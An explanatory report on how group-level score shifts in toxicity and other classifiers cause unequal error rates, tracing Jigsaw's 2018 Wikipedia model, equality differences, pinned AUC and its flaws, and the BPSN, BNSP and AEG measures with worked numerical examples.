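# Score shifts between groups as a source of bias in machine-learning classifiers, and how they are detected

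## How a shift in one group's scores turns into errors

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, or X-rays with and without signs of disease. In machine learning, engineers build one by fitting a model to examples that people have labelled. Many of these models give each item a numerical score rather than a yes or no. A higher score means that the item is more likely, according to the model, to have the property sought. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold and treats every item that scores above it as positive.

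A score shift occurs when one group's items tend to score higher or lower than other items with the same true label. For instance, harmless comments that mention gay people may score higher than other harmless comments, and toxic comments that mention gay people may score higher than other toxic comments. The model can then rank comments almost perfectly within each group and still make many errors, because a threshold that suits one group is too high or too low for the other. The same concern arises with criminal risk scores, face recognition and medical imaging.

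### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Content moderation is an everyday use of scores. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a developer guide to the company's free filter for harmful content, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence.

A positive example is an item that actually has the property the classifier is meant to detect, such as a toxic comment for a toxicity classifier, and a negative example is one that lacks it, such as a friendly comment. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags at a given threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of positives that it wrongly passes. Moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other. *Classification*, a page from Google's machine-learning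 course, illustrates this with a spam filter: someone who would rather see some spam than lose an important business email should accept more missed spam in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Neither rate depends on the base rate, the share of a group's items that are truly positive, because each is calculated from positives alone or negatives alone. The base rate still greatly affects what moderators see, because even a modest false positive rate produces many wrong flags when applied to a very large number of harmless comments.

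Researchers often use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to judge a model without choosing a threshold. The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of positives that the classifier labels positive) against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding two points to every score in a group leaves the AUC within that group unchanged. A good AUC within each group is therefore no evidence against a shift between them.

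Two further ideas concern comparisons between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition that they call equalized odds. Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision, Y for the true label and A for the group, with 0 and 1 as the possible values of each. The condition is then

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

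For y = 0, this makes the false positive rates equal. For y = 1, it makes the true positive rates equal, and therefore the false negative rates too. Hardt and his co-authors extend the idea from decisions to scores. A score meets equalized odds if, among people with the same true label, it has the same distribution in both groups. Every threshold then gives both groups the same error rates. A shift in one group's scores makes these distributions differ, which breaks the condition.

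Calibration differs from equalized odds in that it concerns what a score means to the person who reads it, not how people with the same true label are treated. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines it as the requirement that, within each group, about a fraction z of the people to whom a model assigns a probability z of being positive turn out positive. A model can satisfy one criterion without the other, and scores that are calibrated in both groups may still run higher in one of them when base rates differ.

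### Four sets of scores

Comparing the average score of two whole groups would be a poor way to look for a shift, because the averages can differ even when there is no shift. Suppose that harmless comments average 0 and toxic comments average 4, whichever group they concern. If 10% of the comments about one group are toxic and 30% of those about the other are, the group averages are 0.4 and 1.2. The second average is three times the first only because the base rates differ.

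Splitting the test data by true label as well as by group makes a score shift visible. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) call the items tied to one identity the subgroup and all the remaining items the background. This gives four sets: background negatives, background positives, subgroup negatives and subgroup positives. When each set's scores are plotted as a curve, an upward shift puts both subgroup curves further to the right than the background curves for the same labels. The distance between the two subgroup curves can stay the same.

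This comparison depends on accurate labels. If annotators wrongly mark a group's harmless comments as toxic, those comments are counted as positives, and the model's high scores for them look correct. Borkan and his colleagues say that they assume reliable labels and that this assumption fails in some uses.

A comparison between groups also depends on the content of their test sets, because one harmless comment can be much harder to classify than another. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four large language models as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck, a suite of short test statements about seven groups. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But the suite includes reclaimed slurs, which group members use among themselves without hostility, for only some of the groups,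 and these made up 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people. Much of the apparent bias came from this difference in content, since the model's excess for statements about Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points when Wang and Song kept only sentences that appear in identical form for all seven groups.

A researcher can define a subgroup by whom a text mentions or by who wrote it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) groups comments by identity terms such as "gay", since information about authors and readers is often unavailable. Other researchers have inferred authors' demographics or compared dialects. The choice changes whom the errors affect. If the subgroup is comments that mention Muslims, false positives affect anyone who writes about Muslims, and false negatives leave Muslims exposed to abuse. If it is comments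 by Muslims, false positives affect what Muslims write on any subject.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores of background negatives are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of background positives have the same spread but mean 4. The subgroup's scores are shifted up by 2, so its negatives have mean 2 and its positives have mean 6. The model ranks very well within each group, where a random positive outscores a random negative 99.8% of the time.

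The natural threshold for the background is 2, halfway between its two means. Each mean is two standard deviations from the threshold, and 2.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on one side, so the classifier gets 2.3% of the background's negatives and 2.3% of its positives wrong. The subgroup's negatives are centred on the threshold, so half of them are misclassified as positive. The mean of its positives is four standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier misses only about 3 in 100,000 of them.

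| Threshold | Background false positives | Background false negatives | Subgroup false positives | Subgroup false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

No threshold keeps both the false positive rate and the false negative rate low for both groups. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the subgroup's false positive rate to 15.9%, but the classifier then misses 15.9% of the background's positives. At 4, the subgroup has the low error rates that the background had at 2, but the classifier misses half of the background's positives.

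Suppose the base rate of toxic comments is 10% in both groups and the threshold is 2. Among 1,000 subgroup comments, the classifier flags practically all of the 100 toxic ones and 450 of the 900 harmless ones, so about four in five flags are wrong. Among 1,000 background comments, about one in six flags is wrong.

When the subgroup is small, tuning the threshold may well cause this problem rather than prevent it, because the larger group supplies most of the errors that the tuning counts and so determines where the threshold falls. Suppose that 5% of all items belong to the subgroup, that half of the items in each group are positive, and that both kinds of error count equally. The threshold that minimises the total number of errors is then about 2.1. It gives the subgroup a false positive rate of roughly 46%, while the overall error rate is only 3.4%, which would concern few engineers.

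The shift also changes how likely an item with a given score is to be positive. If half of each group's items are positive, a background item with a score of 3 has a 98% probability of being positive, while a subgroup item with the same score has a 2% probability. A moderator who interprets the two scores the same way will badly misjudge one of the items.

Separate thresholds would solve the problem here. With a threshold of 2 for the background and 4 for the subgroup, every error rate is 2.3%. Hardt and colleagues describe a similar construction, with normal scores and a constant added for one group. They say that such groups have "matching" ROC curves, meaning that the curves trace the same path but the groups reach a given point on it at different thresholds. They call the curves identical only when the thresholds also coincide, as equalized odds requires. However, using separate thresholds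 requires knowing each item's group when classifying it. A program can search a comment for the word "gay" but often cannot determine who wrote it.

### Which group suffers which error

As the table shows, an upward shift causes false positives inside the subgroup. The false negatives appear in the background, and they become numerous only once someone raises the threshold to reduce the subgroup's false positives. If harmless comments about gay people score too high and a website responds by flagging less, most of the additional abuse it misses will have nothing to do with gay people. The subgroup also loses a little protection, since its own false negative rate rises from almost nothing to 2.3% between thresholds 2 and 4, compared with 50% for the background.

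A downward shift causes false negatives inside the subgroup. If the subgroup's scores shift down by 2 instead of up, its means become −2 and 2, and the threshold of 2 misses half of its positives while flagging almost none of its negatives. Lowering the threshold to 0 fixes this but flags half of the background's negatives.

Wang and Song found subgroup false negatives in current models. On hateful sentences that were identical except for the group named, two of their four models missed statements about women more often than statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A downward shift in scores would produce this error, but Wang and Song counted the labels the models gave, without placing a threshold on a score, which weakens the evidence for a shift. The models' stated reasons also suggest something more specific than a general lowering of scores. In 22 of the 30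 sentence templates where the worse model failed on women, it described the hostility as personal or said it was not aimed at a group, yet described the same words as an attack on a protected group when they were about at least one other group. Wang and Song acknowledge that models' explanations do not always reflect what produced the answer, but the contrast is hard to attribute to chance wording.

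Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that over-flagging and under-protection share a cause and tend to fall on the same communities. A pure shift in scores cannot produce high rates of both errors in a group whose positives and negatives the model separates well. In the worked example, the subgroup's false negative rate is under 2.3% at any threshold below 4, and its false positive rate is under 2.3% at any threshold above 4. When both rates are high in one group, the model must be failing to separate that group's positives from its negatives, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

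Their own measurements include a case with both faults. They tested an open toxicity classifier in eleven languages on two kinds of statement: harmless ones that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult in order to reject it, and hateful ones that contain no slurs or profanity. The typical score of a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of the harmless statements in French and 58% in Portuguese, and it missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese. As expected from the worked example, Portuguese, with its higher scores, had more false positives, and French had more false negatives. But the AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Giving each language its own threshold would therefore even out the two kinds of error but leave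 many of both.

### Bias in the model and unfairness in its use

Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, distinguish unintended bias, which is a property of the model, from unfairness, which is a harmful effect on people. Every classifier has an intended bias, they write, as a toxicity model is supposed to give toxic comments higher scores. The bias is unintended when the model performs better for some groups than for others, such as on comments about them, and its makers did not want that difference. Whether the model is unfair depends on how someone uses the scores, so a score shift and the errors it causes do not settle whether anyone is treated unfairly.

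"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" gives the example of a model that scores comments containing the word "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic, and considers three ways a website might use the same scores. If the site deletes every comment above the threshold, people will find it hard to discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word appear earlier, which disadvantages people whose comments lack it. If moderators group comments for review but the site publishes the whole batch together, the bias may have no unfair effect on any author.

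Hardt and his co-authors treat a violation of their criterion, equalized odds, as a reason to look more closely. They do not claim that violating it proves unfairness or that meeting it proves fairness. Borkan and his colleagues note that some differences between score distributions are harmless. In the worked example, a shift of 0.1 would hardly matter.

The distinction matters in practice because the maker of a model often does not control how it is used. Jigsaw's Perspective API, a public service for scoring comments, offers one set of scores for several purposes. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, publishers can use the scores to give feedback to commenters, help moderators review comments, or let readers filter out toxic language. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.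 OpenAI suggests a similar range of uses for its own filter, from blocking content to intervening with the accounts behind it, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic blocking decision". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also warns that the model may still be biased towards certain demographic attributes, even after training on synthetic sentences meant to reduce the problem.

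Some of these uses involve no threshold. When moderators work down a sorted list, the order of the comments is what matters, and a shift disturbs that order too. In the worked example, a random harmless comment from the subgroup outscores a random toxic comment from the background about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.25% when both comments come from the same group. Measures that compare scores across the four sets can detect this without a threshold.

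## The 2018 Wikipedia toxicity model and the failure of the first metric

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw devised one such measure, which they presented at a conference in 2018, after they found a score shift in their own model. They had trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled a comment as toxic if it was so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make a reader leave the discussion, and as non-toxic otherwise. Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

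Users outside the company noticed the same thing after the Perspective API launched. They found that "I am a lesbian" scored 0.51 and "I am a man" 0.2, according to a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. *FATES Bias Analysis*, a notebook of code and results for Jigsaw's models, lists the first public version's scores for some very short test phrases. "Respect homosexual" scored 0.83, "murder american" 0.81 and "hug mexican" 0.10. Any threshold low enough to flag "murder american" would also have flagged "respect homosexual".

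### How the training data caused the shift

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms and compared how often each one appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. Several other terms, though not all, were similarly overrepresented in toxic comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
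|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |

About 9.6% of all the comments were toxic, so these percentages imply that about 3 × 9.6 / 0.5, or 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted 868 comments containing the word in the released data, of which 57.4% were toxic. That leaves only about 370 harmless comments, among nearly 160,000, from which a model could learn that people also use the word in ordinary conversation.

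Training adjusts a network to make fewer errors on its examples, and in these examples the word "gay" alone predicted toxicity fairly well. Such networks can learn to use context, but Dixon and colleagues explain that no error signal forces them to do so when the data contain too few cases where context matters. The network then treats the word as a sign of toxicity wherever it occurs, which raises the scores of harmless and toxic comments alike.

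Length made the problem worse, because toxic comments tended to be shorter than harmless ones and the network was sensitive to length. A short, friendly sentence containing the word "gay", such as "I am a gay man", therefore resembled the toxic examples in two ways.

The usual test would not have revealed any of this. The model had an AUC of 0.960 on 31,866 comments that the researchers had set aside from the same source. Only about one in 200 of these comments contained the word "gay", and a high score for those was right more often than wrong because the test comments had the same imbalance as the training comments.

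The way researchers gather toxic comments can produce such an imbalance even where ordinary conversation has none. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) notes that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, so a random sample would contain very few. Many researchers instead search for keywords and topics that attract abuse. This finds more toxic examples for the same effort, but it can also associate the names of the abused groups with the toxic label, which biases the resulting model against the people the data were meant to help protect.

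### Template sentences and equality differences

To look for the shift directly, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentences with a gap and filled it with one identity term after another. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I hate all ___", and half harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". Since every term went into the same templates, the sentences about gay people and those about Canadians differed only in the term. This avoids the problem in Wang and Song's HateCheck results, where the statements about one group were harder to classify than those about another.

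Few people write comments like "hug mexican". The code documentation for Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis* describes a more realistic alternative, which the developers call a "fuzzed" test set. They take real Wikipedia comments and replace each identity term with another chosen at random. If the model does much worse on the altered comments than on the originals, it was probably relying on the particular terms. This approach keeps the variety of real comments, though a random replacement sometimes changes what a comment means.

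With the templates in hand, the researchers needed a number to summarise how unevenly a model treated the terms. They chose the threshold at which the model's false positive and false negative rates were equal on the general test set, and then calculated both rates for the template sentences, first for all terms together (FPR and FNR) and then for each term t separately (FPRₜ and FNRₜ). Their two measures add up the gaps:

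False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

If the overall false positive rate is 10% and the rate for "gay" is 60%, then "gay" adds 0.5 to the first sum. Both sums are zero when the model meets equalized odds across the terms.

The sums are easy to calculate but lose a good deal of information. Because of the absolute values, a term the model flags too often counts the same as one it flags too rarely. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of error in a model they trained on another set of comments, which wrongly flagged sentences containing "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian" and tended to miss toxic sentences containing "straight". They also point out that a useless model that gives every sentence the same label gets a perfect result, because its error rates are the same for every term and both sums are zero.

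The sums also grow with the number of terms, even if the typical gap stays the same. For this reason, *Behind the Mask* (2022), a study of software that hides people's names in documents, divides the false negative sum by the number of groups. *C2PO* (2025) still applies the undivided sums to language models, and *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) applies them to domains instead of identity groups. Both papers also add the two sums into a single total, which makes a score shift harder to detect. An upward shift shows up as a high false positive rate and a low false negative rate for the same group, and the total hides that pattern.

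### Repairing the model by adding data

If too few harmless examples caused the shift, adding more should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues tested this by adding 4,620 harmless texts to the training data, enough to bring the proportion of toxic examples for each of the most affected terms into line with the whole dataset. This was a large change for a word like "gay", because the dataset had about nine harmless comments for every toxic one, but fewer than one among comments containing that word. They balanced the examples separately for each range of comment lengths so that the network would also see short harmless texts containing these terms.

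The original problem was that harmless comments containing the terms were hard to find, so the researchers took the new texts from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. To check this, they had 1,000 of the texts labelled, and 99.5% were labelled harmless.

Any improvement in the repaired model might have come from the extra data alone, or from including article text. The researchers therefore trained a control model with 4,620 added texts, chosen at random from Wikipedia articles and roughly the same length as those used in the repair. Because training results also vary by chance, they trained the original, control and repaired models ten times each.

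| Measure | Original | Repaired | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| AUC on general comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |

A single model cannot have a false positive difference of 74.13. Two rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the sum over 50 terms cannot exceed 50. The actual limit is lower, about 25, because the overall rate is the average of the individual terms' rates when each term has equally many sentences. The sum is largest when the model wrongly flags every harmless sentence for half of the terms and none for the other half. The overall rate is then 0.5, and each of the 50 terms adds 0.5 to the sum.

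The published figures are almost certainly sums over all ten training runs. Zhang and colleagues reprint them as 7.413 for the original model and 5.294 for the repaired one, exactly a tenth of the published values, among results they describe as averages of ten runs. The project's own code also supports this reading. A notebook by Conversation AI (2018) groups a model's training runs into a "family" and calculates one equality difference for each family.

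Dividing by ten shows that in a typical run of the original model, the false positive rate for a term was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate, compared with about 11 points after the repair. The added texts removed a little under a third of the difference, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. Adding random texts did not help, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the balance of examples and not from the extra data alone.

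The false negative difference also fell, by 16%, although the researchers had added only harmless texts and were trying to reduce false positives. One would expect this from correcting an upward shift. Before the repair, the model scored everything about the affected groups too high, so it missed unusually few of the toxic sentences about them. Lowering those scores would raise the groups' false negative rates towards the average, which would reduce the sum and so register as an improvement. Some of the gain in equality may therefore come from missing more abuse of gay people, but one can't tell from the sum whether it does.

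Zhang and colleagues later obtained a similar result without adding any text. They weighted the training comments so that some counted more than others. A comment's weight is its label's share of all comments, divided by that label's share of comments with the same identity terms and a similar length. Ignoring length, a harmless comment containing "gay" would have a weight of about 2.1 (0.904 / 0.426) and a toxic one a weight of about 0.17 (0.096 / 0.574). On the Wikipedia data, this gave a false positive difference of 4.80 per run, slightly better than the 5.29 from adding texts, and an AUC of 0.956 on general comments. Because the weighting changed only the balance of the examples, the result strengthens the case that the imbalance caused much of the shift.

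They also tried adding data with a different type of network and a much larger collection of about 1.8 million comments from another website. Adding 15,249 texts from the Wikipedia data reduced the false positive difference from 3.09 to 0.18 per run. The false negative difference changed very little, and not by a statistically significant amount.

All of these improvements call for a little caution, because the researchers chose the terms by hand and used the same list to find the imbalance and to build the test. A slur or nickname missing from the list could have the same problem without affecting the repair or the test result. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on a fixed list and hoped to automate the search for terms. They also noted that words such as "white" and "black" have many uses unrelated to identity.

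### Pinned AUC

The equality differences require a threshold, so they are little help to moderators who sort comments by score. Dixon and colleagues therefore wanted a measure they could calculate directly from the scores. They used a simulation to explain why the ordinary AUC was inadequate.

In the simulation, an imaginary model scores comments containing the words "tall", "average" and "short". It gives much higher scores to comments containing "short", whether they are toxic or not, and treats the other two groups alike. It ranks toxic comments above harmless ones equally well within each group, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three and does not reveal the problem. Combining the groups lowers the AUC to 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments outscore toxic comments from the other groups. The drop shows that something is wrong, but it does not identify the group, and a low AUC could have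 many other causes.

Their solution was to test each group in the company of everyone else. For a group t, they take a sample of comments from the group, s(Dₜ), and an equally large sample from the full dataset, s(D). They put the two samples together and calculate the AUC of the mixture:

pDₜ = s(Dₜ) + s(D), with |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|

pAUCₜ = AUC(pDₜ)

They called the result pinned AUC, because the second sample "pins" the group to the overall distribution.

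| Measure | "Tall" | "Average" | "Short" | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Pinned AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | – |

The shifted group has the lowest pinned AUC, as intended. The other two groups are also well below 0.93, even though the model scores them normally, because a third of the full dataset is "short" comments and every mixture includes some of them. A pinned AUC therefore means little by itself and is useful mainly for comparing groups.

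To summarise the groups in one number, the researchers defined a pinned AUC equality difference, Σₜ |AUC − pAUCₜ|, where AUC is calculated on the combined data. Their simulation is an awkward case for this sum, because "short" adds nothing to it while "tall" and "average" add 0.05 each. The pinned AUC for "short" equals the combined AUC of 0.79 because of the groups' proportions. If the three groups are the same size, "short" comments make up one third of the combined data and two thirds of the mixture used for their pinned AUC. In both cases, four ninths of the pairs of a harmless and a toxic comment contain one "short" comment and one from another group, so the shift lowers the AUC by the same amount.

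With 50 terms this hardly matters, because each term supplies only 2% of the combined data. On the template sentences, the pinned AUC equality difference, again summed over ten runs, was 6.37 for the original model, 4.07 for the repaired one and 6.84 for the random control. The notebook by Conversation AI has a smaller comparison, with three training runs of each model and squared differences. The repaired model again did best, with 0.016 against 0.036 for the original and 0.076 for the random control. The control's result was about twice the original's, so random additions or chance variation in training seem able to change these sums quite a lot.

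### Why its authors gave up pinned AUC

The same researchers and their colleague Daniel Borkan later advised against using the measure on most data. Their paper, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), begins with a hypothetical subgroup whose scores are shifted upwards and whose pinned AUC is 0.94. They then change the number of toxic and harmless comments in the subgroup without changing the score distributions. The pinned AUC rises when there are more toxic and fewer harmless comments, as if the model had become less biased, and falls when there are fewer toxic and more harmless ones.

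The reason becomes clear when one takes the measure apart. Since the AUC is the share of negative–positive pairs that the model orders correctly, one can work it out by counting pairs. (Statisticians call the number of correctly ordered pairs the Mann–Whitney U statistic.) The mixture for a subgroup has two sources of negatives and two sources of positives. Let B⁻ and B⁺ be the numbers of negatives and positives from the background sample, and S⁻ and S⁺ the numbers from the subgroup. The total number of pairs is

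N = (B⁻ + S⁻)(B⁺ + S⁺).

Multiplying this out gives four products, one for each way of pairing a source of negatives with a source of positives. Within each kind of pair, the share that the model orders correctly is itself an AUC. Pinned AUC is therefore a weighted average of four AUCs, and the weights are the proportions of pairs of each kind:

pAUC = (B⁻B⁺/N) × AUC(background negatives, background positives)
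+ (S⁻S⁺/N) × AUC(subgroup negatives, subgroup positives)
+ (B⁻S⁺/N) × AUC(background negatives, subgroup positives)
+ (S⁻B⁺/N) × AUC(subgroup negatives, background positives)

An upward shift in the subgroup's scores leaves the first two AUCs unchanged, since each compares comments from the same source. It raises the third, because toxic subgroup comments move even further above harmless background comments. Only the fourth falls, because harmless subgroup comments move up among the toxic background comments. How far pinned AUC falls therefore depends on the weight of the fourth AUC, which depends on how many comments of each kind there are.

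If the subgroup and the background have the same proportion of toxic comments, each of the four comparisons has a weight of 0.25, whether that proportion is 10% or 50%. If half of the background comments but two thirds of the subgroup comments are toxic, the weight of the fourth comparison drops to 0.17. In the Wikipedia data, where 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic compared with 9.6% overall, it would be only 0.05.

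| Comparison | Weight, both half toxic | Weight, subgroup two thirds toxic | Weight, "gay" in the Wikipedia data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background negatives, background positives | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Subgroup negatives, subgroup positives | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Background negatives, subgroup positives | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Subgroup negatives, background positives | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

In the earlier worked example, where the subgroup's scores are 2 points too high, its pinned AUC is 0.979 with the first set of weights, 0.985 with the second and 0.996 with the third. The last figure is almost as high as the model's AUC of 0.998 within each group. So if anyone had calculated pinned AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments, the imbalance that caused the Wikipedia model to overrate comments containing "gay" would also have hidden most of the resulting shift.

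Borkan and colleagues used the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model to confirm the problem. The template set contains 1,514 sentences with the word "gay", half of them toxic. The researchers deleted a random half of the harmless ones, which left 1,136 sentences, about two thirds of them toxic, and repeated this 100 times with different random deletions. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on average, although the model had not changed. That made "gay" look no worse than "lesbian", which stayed at 0.91. For a later version of the model, which had a much smaller score shift, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.96 to 0.97.

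The change in weights is enough to explain the rise. Suppose the other three comparisons were nearly perfect, so that the whole shortfall of 0.13 in the original result came from harmless "gay" sentences scoring higher than toxic sentences about other groups. Reducing the weight of that comparison from 0.25 to 0.17 would shrink the shortfall to about 0.09 and raise the pinned AUC to about 0.91.

This criticism doesn't apply to the 2018 comparison between the original and repaired models, because every term in the template set had the same proportion of toxic sentences. Real comments are seldom so balanced, and deleting comments until they are would waste data. *Hands-on Tutorial*, a teaching notebook that works with real comments, uses a partial solution called "normalized pinned AUC". It leaves out the comparison within the background and takes a plain average of the other three, so the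 numbers of comments no longer affect the weights. But an average can still hide which comparison is low, and therefore whether the subgroup is likely to get more false positives or more false negatives. The measures that Borkan and colleagues introduced to replace pinned AUC keep the comparisons separate.

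## Seven simulated distributions and what each measure detects

Splitting a test set by group and by true label gives four sets of scores. Borkan and colleagues proposed replacing pinned AUC with five measures, each of which compares only two of these sets. They simulated seven ways a subgroup's scores can differ from the background's and calculated all five measures for each. Because the faults in simulated scores are known in advance, it is easy to check which ones change each measure.

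### The five measures

Pick one item at random from each set. Let b⁻ and b⁺ be the scores of the background's negative and positive, and s⁻ and s⁺ those of the subgroup's. Writing P for probability, the first three measures are:

Subgroup AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻)

BPSN AUC = P(b⁺ > s⁻)

BNSP AUC = P(s⁺ > b⁻)

Subgroup AUC is the AUC computed on the subgroup alone. It measures separability, meaning how well the scores distinguish the subgroup's positives from its negatives. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive".

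A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives in the subgroup. If a harmless comment about gay people scores 0.7 and a toxic comment about something else scores 0.6, any threshold below 0.7 flags the harmless comment and any threshold from 0.6 upwards misses the toxic one, so no threshold classifies both correctly. The BPSN AUC falls as such pairs become more common. If a website chooses a threshold that suits the background, most of the resulting errors will be harmless subgroup comments that it flags. A low BNSP AUC suggests the opposite problem, in which toxic subgroup comments score below harmless background ones and the classifier tends to miss them.

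The other two measures, the Average Equality Gaps or AEGs, compare items that have the same true label:

Positive AEG = P(s⁺ > b⁺) − ½

Negative AEG = P(s⁻ > b⁻) − ½

The ideal gap is zero, because belonging to the subgroup should not affect an item's chance of outscoring another item with the same label. Gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive gap means the subgroup's scores tend to be higher.

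The worked example from the start of the report shows how the five measures are related. The background's negatives and positives had means of 0 and 4, the subgroup's had means of 2 and 6, and every standard deviation was 1. The difference between two such independent scores is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √2. Each probability is therefore Φ(gap / √2), where gap is the distance between the two means and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

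| Measure | Gap between means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0.998 |
| BPSN AUC | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.92 |
| BNSP AUC | 6 − 0 = 6 | above 0.999 |
| Positive AEG | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42 |
| Negative AEG | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42 |

The shift leaves the subgroup AUC almost perfect. The BPSN AUC is lower than the BNSP AUC and both AEGs are positive, which together indicate an upward shift.

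The BPSN AUC and the AEGs respond to different sizes of shift. The values below show both measures as the subgroup's scores move up by different amounts, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Upward shift | BPSN AUC | Each AEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The AEGs rise mostly while the shift is still small, then level off near their maximum. The BPSN AUC barely changes at first and then drops quickly.

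### Computing them

All five measures are based on counting pairs, so each is a form of the Mann–Whitney U statistic divided by the number of pairs. Ranks give U without comparing every pair. Suppose two negatives score 0.3 and 0.6 and two positives score 0.5 and 0.9. In the combined list, the positives have ranks 2 and 4, which sum to 6. Subtracting n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of positives, leaves U = 3. Three of the four pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUC is 0.75.

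In practice, any function that calculates an AUC is enough:

1. Score the test set and split it into the four sets.
2. For the three AUCs, pass the function one set of negatives and one set of positives, chosen as in the formulas above.
3. For each AEG, take the two sets that share a true label. Mark the subgroup's items as "positive" and the background's as "negative", whatever their real label, calculate the AUC and subtract 0.5.
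4. Count a tie as half a correct pair.

Hugging Face's *bias auc* provides open-source code for the AUC measures. For each item, users supply the groups it targets, its true label and the model's outputs.

The third step avoids a trap in the published formula. Borkan and colleagues write the positive AEG as

½ − MWU(D_g⁺, D⁺) / (|D_g⁺| |D⁺|),

where D_g⁺ is the set of subgroup positives, D⁺ is the set of background positives and MWU is the U statistic. But two samples have two U statistics, one for each sample's wins, and they add up to the number of pairs. The formula agrees with the probability definition only if U counts the background's wins. The other U reverses the sign, and a program that reports the smaller of the two loses the sign altogether.

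### The seven shapes

In each simulation, Borkan and colleagues compared a subgroup with a background whose positives and negatives the model separates well.

| Shape of the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small upward shift | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Large upward shift | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Large upward shift, mostly positives | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
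| Large downward shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Low separability | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wide scores without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wide scores with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
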